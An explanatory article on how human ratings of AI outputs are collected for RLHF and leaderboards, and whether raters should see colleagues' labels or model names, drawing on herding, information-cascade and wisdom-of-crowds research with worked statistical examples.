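# Should human raters of AI outputs see other raters' judgments or know which model they are rating?

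## How people's ratings of AI outputs are collected and used

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater may pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a single answer, or mark an answer as harmful. One recorded judgment by one rater on one item is called a label. Companies use many thousands of labels to train the next version of a system, rank it against rivals, or report on its safety.

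Raters' pay and skill vary widely. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist in California who scores anonymized chat histories from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT against a rubric, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Volunteers on public ranking sites compare models without pay.

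Whoever designs the rating screen decides what a rater sees besides the item, such as colleagues' labels or the model's name. Following a label from start to finish shows why that choice can matter.

### From a prompt to a score

The best-documented use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's choices. A typical run starts with 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the requests that users send or might send, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook. The team then samples four to eight responses to each prompt, varying the model and the amount of randomness so that the responses differ enough for raters to compare. A rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the two responses form a preference pair. The handbook assumes three raters per pair and a cost of $2 to $5 per comparison.

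Next the team has to merge the labels. Under the handbook's rule, they discard any pair on which fewer than 70% of the raters agree. With three raters, that leaves only the unanimous pairs, since a two-to-one split is 67%. Other projects keep more of the pairs. The MultiPref dataset has four labels for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and the majority vote is the official answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the same data for training but drew one of the four labels at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists datasets that use a single person's label, others that use a majority vote, and one that uses social media upvotes, which people often cast after seeing the running total.

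These figures are only indications. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the method. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data was gathered, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments went into the latest models.

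The merged labels have several uses. In training, a company uses them to teach a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher on the reward model. The reward model replaces the raters in scoring these responses, which no person will read. On a leaderboard, the labels determine how models rank. In a safety report, they are summarized as a figure such as the share of responses that raters found harmful.

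Reward models and leaderboards both need a way of turning choices into numbers, and most take it from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strength scores of A and B, and only the difference between them matters. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) gives the formula in this form for reward models, where each response to a prompt has its own score. The public leaderboard Arena instead computes one score for each model from visitors' votes, according to its *FAQ*.

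Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose A over B. The odds are three to one, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Suppose B beats a third response, C, by the same margin. The gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters, judging alone, prefer response A to response B. The gap between the two responses' scores is then ln(60/40), or 0.41. If ten of the other 40 raters see how the majority voted and switch to A, the gap more than doubles to ln(70/30), or 0.85, even though neither response has changed. The formula doesn't account for how raters arrived at their choices.

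### What else may be on the screen

Besides the item and the instructions, a rater may see other raters' labels, those raters' identities, the source of the text (which model, which company, or a human), and an AI system's verdict.

What raters get to see often has little to do with measurement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, describes a worker called Katya who wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria for the data company Mercor. She shared a Slack channel with several hundred others on the same project, but nobody told her whose AI she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client". Her work then went to reviewers, who would have seen it as they judged it.

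Raters may also see AI-written material besides the responses they are rating. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters of search answers saw the candidate responses beside an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained. The stated purpose was to base judgments on accurate information rather than the rater's intuition, but the model's analysis also helped set the criteria by which raters judged the responses.

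Seeing more than the item can distort raters' judgments through anchoring or herding. Anchoring occurs when a value seen beforehand pulls a person's own judgment toward it. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) points out that when interviewers remind survey respondents of their previous answer, the respondents tend to report that it still applies. Herding is following other people's judgments instead of one's own reading of the item, as the ten dissenters did in the example above. Herding requires other people, but an anchor can come from any source, including a machine or one's own earlier answer.

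Showing raters each other's judgments or telling them which model they are rating makes their errors less independent. Errors are independent if, for a given item, knowing one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. This independence is a large part of why a second label is worth paying for. Two pharmacists who grade the same answer in separate rooms come close to it. If one misreads milligrams as micrograms, that is no reason to suspect the other of the same slip. But if both use the same misprinted dosing table, their errors are no longer independent, even though neither has seen the other's label.

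Studies usually protect ratings by blinding raters, which means withholding information that could sway their judgment but is irrelevant to what they are judging. *Too Good to Be Real* (2026) hid vote counts, timestamps and the author's identity from raters who compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave its raters two anonymous documents headed "Report 1" and "Report 2". For *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether assistants apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit, three raters labelled each item without seeing any labels from the dataset's authors.

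### What the rater is there to do

The definition of blinding doesn't settle which information bears on a rater's judgment, because that depends on the question the rater is supposed to answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that companies tend to conflate.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to review. His main example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. If a designer thinks a rater has mislabeled an item, the designer can overrule the label.

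In the second role, raters supply evidence, either about a fact or about what some community believes or prefers. A designer who disagrees with them therefore has a reason to reconsider. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' judgment with the designers', but he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

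The third role is authority. A representative group of raters decides how the system should behave, and the decision is binding because of who the raters are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and doubts that a lone rater could ever have this authority.

Coyne works out what each role implies for selecting, instructing and checking raters and for merging their labels. The same reasoning applies to what raters see on screen. For example, a user who mentions that she drinks most evenings asks how much of an over-the-counter painkiller she can take for a bad back. The chatbot gives a borderline answer, stating the maximum daily dose printed on the packet and adding one line that advises her to ask a pharmacist about the alcohol.

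If the rater's job is to extend the designers' preferences, a rater judging a medical answer has to decide whether it fits the company's medical policy. The rater should therefore be able to see the policy and the designers' rulings on similar cases, and to ask the designers questions. Another rater's label is much less useful because it is just another guess at what the designers would say.

A pharmacist judging whether a dose is safe for a particular user needs the drug's official label, interaction data, and the whole conversation. The designers' opinion has no special weight, because Coyne assumes they know no more about medication doses than the raters do. A colleague's rating should stay hidden until the pharmacist has recorded her own. Otherwise she may copy it, and the company will have paid for a second rating that adds no independent evidence.

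When ratings are used as evidence of public attitudes, members of the public who report their own reactions to an answer should not see how others reacted, but someone hired to estimate what most people would think could reasonably consult a poll.

When raters act as an authority, the question becomes whether a chatbot should give doses at all to people who drink. Panel members can be told what the company will do with their votes, since one of Coyne's sample questions for this role is whether the system should be able to produce the output. They should not see the company's preferred answer, because their standing depends on being independent of the company. It is less clear whether they should be allowed to hear one another, though Coyne compares them to legislatures and juries, which both deliberate. None of these versions requires the rater to know which company's model wrote the answer.

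Coyne thinks mixing authority and extension is flatly inconsistent and recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions, each with its own pipeline. A policy reviewer, a pharmacist and a public panel would then each rate the painkiller answer on a separate screen. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each verdict counts.

### The screen as a measuring instrument

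A rating screen can affect the ratings people give, even when the role is settled and everything extraneous is hidden. Eckman and colleagues compare it to a web survey. Survey researchers divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming an answer and fitting it to the options offered. The screen's layout can interfere with any of these steps.

Much of their case consists of hypotheses carried over from survey research, but they also report direct tests on raters. In a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, some raters labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language on one screen, while others used a separate screen for each. Raters who used separate screens applied each label more often, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures. In another study, raters flagged fewer tweets later in the sequence, but the design could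 not show whether the raters had tired or the earlier tweets had shifted their standards.

The answer options also matter. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which forced raters to lean one way. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters could choose a tie but were told to do so "very, very rarely". Instructions can completely change what a label means. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters compared answers to coding prompts and were explicitly told to judge which answer better suited a described user, not which was more correct. Merging those labels with accuracy labels would give "A is better" two meanings in the same dataset.

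Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how much the rating format alone affects judgments. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, labelled 720 items. Each rater judged the same items twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two responses. A rater's choice matched the order of that rater's own scores 60% of the time. Two different raters who both used the choice format agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the rater. The 60% figure counts "no preference" in one format and a preference in the other as a mismatch. Treating those cases as compatible raises it to 88%, so outright reversals were uncommon.

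Ratings can also vary when the format stays the same. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, on the same scale and with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the researchers found the "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one response much better.

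Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings can be inconsistent because people often have no opinion until someone asks, and then build one from whatever the question brings to mind. In an extreme case from one dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Across 683 pairs of identical or very similar items scored by the same person, about a fifth differed by 15 points or more. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They say it is an open question whether leaving those raters out would produce a better reward model, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

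If raters form their judgments from cues, then a colleague's label, a well-known model's name or an AI verdict is one more cue, and a prominent one. It should influence raters only weakly when one response is plainly wrong, and most strongly on borderline items like the painkiller answer, where they have little else to go on.

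## Why independent ratings are worth more than copied ones

A company asks five pharmacists to rate the painkiller answer so that their errors cancel when the ratings are averaged. If one pharmacist is too cautious and another skims the line about alcohol, the average is still closer to the truth than most of the five individual ratings. But errors cancel only to the extent that they differ, and a pharmacist who copies a colleague's rating repeats any error in it.

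### How many raters a panel is worth

Suppose each of n raters gives a score equal to the answer's true quality plus an error. All the errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of the summed errors is n lots of σ², one for each rater, plus n(n − 1) lots of rσ², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

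σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent ratings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would provide as much information as the correlated ones at hand:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, five raters are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent raters. At $3 a label, the company pays $15 for what $5 would buy from independent raters. Hiring more people barely helps, because their combined worth approaches 1/r as n grows, which at r = 0.5 is only two independent raters.

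| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 25 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) examines information sources whose errors are correlated and calls the upper bounds on their combined precision "remarkably low".

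Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate probably overstates their independence, because the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 human raters, and an error that most of them shared would count as the right answer. Still, it suggests that human raters' errors are somewhat correlated even without copying, and copying adds to that correlation.

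### What a majority can achieve

The classic result for labels with two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

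Accuracy rises quickly with the number of raters. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three raters is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, and among 25 more than 98%.

The theorem also assumes that the voters' question has a correct answer, such as whether a dose is safe for a particular patient. There may be no correct answer to which of two birthday poems is better, but a company can instead ask which one most users would prefer, and raters can be right or wrong about that.

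Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Hiding each rater's labels from the others stops raters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove common influences such as the misprinted dosing table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even the heat of the room as such influences, and warns that a secret ballot does not make votes statistically independent.

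### How a sequence of raters settles on the wrong label

Two papers showed separately in 1992 that perfectly rational people will copy each other, even without laziness or a wish to fit in. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is very slightly more likely to be better, and each person also has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, reasons that the first person's tip cancels out her own, and chooses A because it was slightly more likely to be better to begin with. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that,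 and all 100 people choose A.

The same thing can happen when people rate AI outputs. Suppose raters label an answer "safe" or "unsafe" one after another, and either label is equally likely to be correct before anyone reads the answer. Each rater's own judgment is right 70% of the time. Each rater sees all the earlier labels, picks the option with more evidence behind it, and follows her own judgment when the evidence is tied.

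The first rater has only her own reading to go on. If the second rater's reading differs from the first label, the evidence is one against one, so he follows his own reading too. Suppose both write "unsafe". A third rater who reads the answer as safe is outnumbered two to one, so she also writes "unsafe". She would have written that whatever her own reading was, so her label gives the fourth rater no new information, and he writes "unsafe" whatever his reading is. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. If the first two raters disagree, their labels cancel out and the third rater relies on her own reading, as the first did.

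The outcome therefore depends on the first pair of raters to agree. Both raters in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The sequence therefore settles on the wrong label with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, however many raters the company adds. A majority of 25 independent raters is wrong about 1.7% of the time. On average, only 3.4 raters contribute their own judgment before the copying begins, and the sequence is about as accurate as a majority of five raters working separately.

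If a rater only wants to get her own label right, it is still sensible for her to join the cascade, since alone she would be wrong 30% of the time. But her copying makes the labels less useful to whoever merges them. Banerjee calls this effect the herd externality, and points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

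The 15.5% depends on what raters do when the evidence is tied. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, raters flip a coin, and the same calculation gives a wrong outcome 24.7% of the time, because the second rater may now match the first by luck. A later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, shows that a first rater whom everyone knows to be slightly more accurate can make things worse. The second rater and everyone after him defer to her, so the group is only as accurate as she is. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority.

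Whether raters fall into a cascade also depends on what they see of each other's work. If they could see the evidence behind every earlier label, the group would eventually reach the right answer. A finely graded confidence scale would also usually prevent a full cascade, because even a small difference in a rater's reading would change the score. The model also assumes that raters reason perfectly and know how accurate their colleagues are, so how much real people copy has to be measured in experiments on crowds.

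### Why copied labels look reliable

Copying is hard to detect afterwards because it improves the statistics that teams use to check their data. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label yes/no items, half of which are truly "yes", and each is right 80% of the time. Working separately, they agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), for a total of 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36. If the second rater instead copies the first on a random half of the items, they agree on all of those and on 68% of the rest. Overall agreement rises to 84% and kappa to 0.68. The second rater is still right only 80% of the time, because the copied labels are as accurate as his own. But the correlation between the raters' errors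 has risen from 0 to 0.5, so the pair is now worth about 1.3 independent raters instead of two.

The rate of agreement between raters puts a ceiling on their accuracy, because two raters who give different yes/no labels cannot both be right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this rate to prove an upper bound on raters' average accuracy, provided that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. In the example above, copying raises the bound from 92% to 96%, while the raters' true accuracy stays at 80%.

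A rule that keeps only items with high agreement makes this worse. With three raters, the handbook's 70% threshold keeps only unanimous items. Three raters who are each right 70% of the time and work separately will be unanimous on 37% of items, and right on 93% of those. If they label in sequence as in the cascade, they will be unanimous on 58% of items but right on only 84% of those, more than doubling the error rate in the data the team keeps.

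More sophisticated methods of merging labels can also go wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Their method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority labels, and calculates how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This can improve on a simple majority when some raters are careless.

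The method usually assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, one rater's label doesn't help predict another's. Under that assumption, frequent agreement is evidence of accuracy. If two equally accurate raters are independent and agree 84% of the time, each must be right about 91% of the time. The copying pair agrees just as often, but their accuracy is only 80%, so an analyst who assumed independence would estimate their error rate at 9% instead of 20%.

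Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the effect on AI judges. Seven models judged ten times whether each response agreed with a reference answer, using three versions of the prompt and two sets of items, for a total of 42 combinations. A standard statistical model that assumes conditional independence underestimated the judges' combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections in all 42. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

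In simulations with a true combined error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, the estimated error rate was about 0.22 too low whether each item had three ratings or twenty. Adding a term for the correlation removed most of the bias when the correlation was moderate, but little of it at 0.9. The size of these errors doesn't carry over to human raters, because ten answers from one model are much more alike than labels from ten people. But the same mechanism applies to human raters. When labels are correlated, more items get all "yes" or all "no" labels, which is also what near-perfect raters would produce.

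Copied labels also inflate the Bradley–Terry gaps that a reward model learns, as when the ten dissenters switched to A. Suppose 70% of people prefer A when judging alone, but raters follow one another as in the cascade. Over many such pairs, each with a long sequence of labels, about 84.5% of the labels will favour A, which doubles the gap. If every label on a single pair favours A, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes those labels slightly more probable. Only the other pairs in the data, or a penalty on large scores, limit the gap. The company would then train its chatbot towards A's qualities as if almost everyone wanted them.

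### Errors that independence cannot remove

Hiding labels does not correct an error that all the raters already share. Suppose the pharmacists rely on the same reference table, and it omits an interaction that matters for one painkiller question in five. Each pharmacist is right only 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, so their overall accuracy is still 70%.

If 25 pharmacists work in separate rooms, their majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the others. The majority is wrong on 19.7% of all questions, compared with 1.7% if their errors were independent, and adding more pharmacists only moves the error rate towards 20%. If they see each other's labels and follow the cascade rule, the error rate rises to 21.6%. Hiding labels makes only a small difference in this example. It helps most when raters' mistakes are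 mainly individual, such as slips, lapses from fatigue and idiosyncratic readings.

Jury theorems assume that votes are independent and that the typical voter is more often right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a basic tension between these assumptions. Votes can look independent if we consider only cases that share the same evidence and circumstances, but in some of those cases the evidence misleads nearly everyone, so the typical voter is more often wrong than right. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that a very large group becomes infallible, but accepts that larger groups may still do better than small ones.

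Only a rater or source that does not share an error can correct it. Choosing raters from different places may not be enough. In Kohli's panel, models from different developers were almost as correlated as models from the same one (0.39 against about 0.44), and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. In the pharmacist example, this would be like hiring from five universities that all teach from the same table.

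### What disagreement tells the company

Some disagreement is useful information rather than error for a majority to outvote. Suppose three pharmacists accept the painkiller answer, and two object that one line about alcohol is too little for someone who drinks most evenings. From the three-to-two split, the company can learn that the answer is borderline. If the two dissenters had seen the other labels and matched the majority, the record would show five pharmacists who found nothing wrong.

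Disagreement among raters also helps identify items that need a second look. Kohli's nine AI judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented. Nine independent judges who were just as accurate would almost never all be wrong, so unanimity here was much weaker evidence than it looked. Dissent still marked the harder items.

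Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that legitimate differences between raters reflect differences in what people value, and that developers should preserve them as an end in themselves (the *Selbstzweck* of the title). They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and attributed less than a quarter of the disagreement to plain error. When developers merge the labels into one verdict, they give a chatbot the same reward for a decisive choice whether raters were nearly unanimous or closely divided. Xu and colleagues compare preserving the disagreement to a court's practice of publishing dissents alongside its one binding ruling.

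This is a position paper without new experiments, and its authors concede that telling a real difference of opinion from a mistake remains hard in practice. Raters sometimes contradict their own earlier choices, so some apparent differences in values may be one person's inconsistency. A company can collect labels before settling that question, as long as it keeps each one. The makers of HelpSteer2 first published only average scores, but they had kept the individual ratings and later released them, which let other researchers study the disagreement. If a rater has copied a colleague, however, nobody can later recover the label she would have given alone.

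## Whether to show raters the labels already given

The case for hiding earlier labels depends on how much people change their answers after seeing someone else's, and whether those changes make their answers more accurate. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly with trivia questions and online votes, and their results conflict.

### Experiments in which earlier answers did harm

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average answer on two questions, every member's answer on two others, and no one else's answers on the remaining two. They earned money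 for answers close to the truth and nothing for agreeing, so their only reason to follow the others was that they thought the others might know something.

The students' answers still converged sharply when they saw each other's answers, and hardly at all when they didn't. The error of the group's average barely changed, so the truth ended up nearer the edge of the narrower range. The students also became more confident. Anyone who consulted twelve such students, fairly sure of themselves and nearly in agreement, would probably trust them more than twelve who had answered alone. A few students entered absurdly large numbers to see how far the displayed average would jump.

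Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News, giving some a fake first vote. Randomizing let them separate the effect of that vote from the quality of the comment. A fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on how its voting began.

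Some of that effect came from turnout, because a visible vote drew in more voters on a site where people mostly voted up. This part wouldn't apply to paid raters, who have to label whatever they are given. But a laboratory experiment with no turnout effect found a similar asymmetry. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) paid 246 people to rate the quality of imaginary items on a slider, with more money for accuracy. Some of them saw a suggested rating, which they could accept or change. Suggesting the top of the scale pushed ratings up, while suggesting the bottom had no effect. In another condition, the suggestion was the group's average from the previous round, which also pushed ratings up even though it was for an unrelated item and so gave no useful information. A rating screen that opens with a colleague's score already filled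 in could inflate scores in the same way.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied song choices, which have no correct answer. More than 14,000 people visited a music site offering up to 48 unknown songs, and some of them could see what earlier visitors had downloaded (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*). Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* reports that the researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw nobody else's choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

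Choosing between two responses is more like choosing among those songs than estimating Swiss murder statistics. When the responses are close in quality, the first rater's choice, if later raters can see it, could decide which one the reward model learns to favour.

### Better individuals, same group

People who look at each other's answers often do become more accurate as individuals. This is compatible with a group that learns nothing, as an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use makes clear:

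error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Error here is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Suppose three raters estimate what percentage of users would find an answer helpful, and the truth is 60. Working alone, they say 30, 50 and 70. Their average is 50, which is off by 10, so its error is 100. The average individual error is 367 and the diversity is 267.

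Now each rater sees the average and moves halfway towards it, so the answers become 40, 50 and 60. The average individual error falls by more than half, to 167. But diversity falls by the same absolute amount, to 67, and the group's average is still 50. The truth was well inside the range of answers and is now at its edge. If the raters moved any further towards 50, the truth would be outside the range.

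Experiments show the same gap. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions, and the median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they saw each other's answers, then to 9.8 after another round. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 people 42 questions, once before and once after showing them other group members' answers. Individual accuracy improved substantially, but the group median's accuracy improved only slightly or not at all.

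Whether each rater's answer or the combined answer needs to be accurate depends on how the answers will be used. A user who asks one pharmacist about a painkiller relies on her answer alone, so it helps if she has consulted her colleagues. A company that merges five labels needs the merged label to be right, and it can average the earlier labels itself, so raters don't need to take them into account.

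### Experiments in which earlier answers helped

Some groups do improve, though, and how they share answers seems to matter. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people make estimates in decentralized networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and centralized ones, where a few people are visible to many others. In the decentralized networks, seeing neighbours' answers improved both individual accuracy and the group's average, according to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*. Centralized groups were more likely to drift into error, as *Cultural selection shapes network structure* notes, because their estimates depended heavily on whether the few central people were right.

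When every later rater sees the first rater's label, the queue is a centralized network with the first rater at its hub. She usually holds that position for reasons unrelated to skill, such as having logged on earliest.

Simoiu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to show earlier answers. Their 1,707 participants gave about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from identifying dog breeds to estimating calories. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no earlier answers, the three most recent answers, the three most confident answers, or the consensus so far (the running median for numerical questions and the most popular options for multiple-choice ones). The first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers.

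| What participants saw | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right | Average relative error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 72% | 0.22 |
| Three most recent answers | 72% | 0.17 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 0.16 |
| Consensus so far | 67% | 0.19 |

Multiple-choice questions are the closest match to labels such as "A is better" or "harmful". On these, the crowd did five percentage points worse when people saw the consensus, and the other displays made almost no difference. The results on numerical questions are less clear. The average error was lower when people saw the consensus, but the crowd's answer ranked worse against those of individuals who had worked alone (63rd percentile instead of 66th). Simoiu and colleagues relied on the ranking, and by that measure showing recent or confident answers had no statistically significant effect.

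They traced the damage to questions whose first three answers happened to be poor. On those questions, crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the consensus did not. Participants could even see how many answers the consensus was based on, so they could have discounted one based on only three.

A running consensus may be the worst display because people follow a summary more readily than a list. In the experiment on full and averaged information, Jayles and colleagues showed some participants up to eleven individual answers and others only the average. Participants gave considerably more weight to the average than to the individual answers, and more still when it summarized more people. A plausible reason is that a list reveals disagreement, while a summary such as "four of five colleagues chose A" doesn't show whether the fifth had a good objection.

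*Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), by the same researchers, also tested choosing which answers to show. People tend to underestimate large quantities. In earlier data, the logarithm of the median guess was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value, so the typical guess for a true value of one million is around 250,000. The researchers used this pattern to estimate the true value and showed participants the answers closest to that estimate. This improved the group's accuracy much more than showing random answers did, while showing answers close to the group's median worked no better than showing random ones.

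The method worked because the researchers knew beforehand which way the group would err. A company that knew its raters' bias equally well could adjust the finished scores instead of influencing the raters. A company without that knowledge that selected which labels to show would be pushing its raters in a direction of its own choosing, without knowing whether this corrected their errors.

### How the first answers explain the conflict

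*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a model built on the Lorenz data to conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. Its effect depends on how varied and how accurate people's answers are before they see each other's. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and tested it on data from several experiments.

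They start from the observation that when people exchange answers, some end up with more influence than others, perhaps because they are more persuasive or more stubborn. In the simplest version, one randomly chosen person gets extra weight, ω, and everyone shares the remainder equally:

group answer = ω × (that person's first answer) + (1 − ω) × (average of all first answers)

Whether the extra weight helps depends on how the first answers are spread around the true value. Suppose ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Five say 80 and five say 120, so their average is correct. If one person who said 80 gets an extra weight of one third, the group's answer drops to about 93. Giving anyone extra weight makes this group's answer worse, because the errors already cancel out.

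Suppose instead that nine people say 80 and one says 1,180, so the average is 190. There is a nine in ten chance that the extra weight goes to someone who said 80. In that case the group's answer falls to 153, and influence has helped by reducing the effect of one wild guess.

Lopsided answers like these are common when people guess at large numbers. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, the first answers to 84% of 32 questions were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most guesses are low and a few are enormous. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore gave each task a score, R, from 0 to 1, for how much better a log-normal distribution fits the first answers than the symmetrical bell curve does. R can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

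They then reanalysed four published experiments, including those by Lorenz and Becker and their colleagues, with 2,885 participants in all. Exchanging answers tended to make the group's average worse when R was below 0.5 and better when it was above. Much of the apparent conflict between the two camps could therefore come from differences in the questions they asked.

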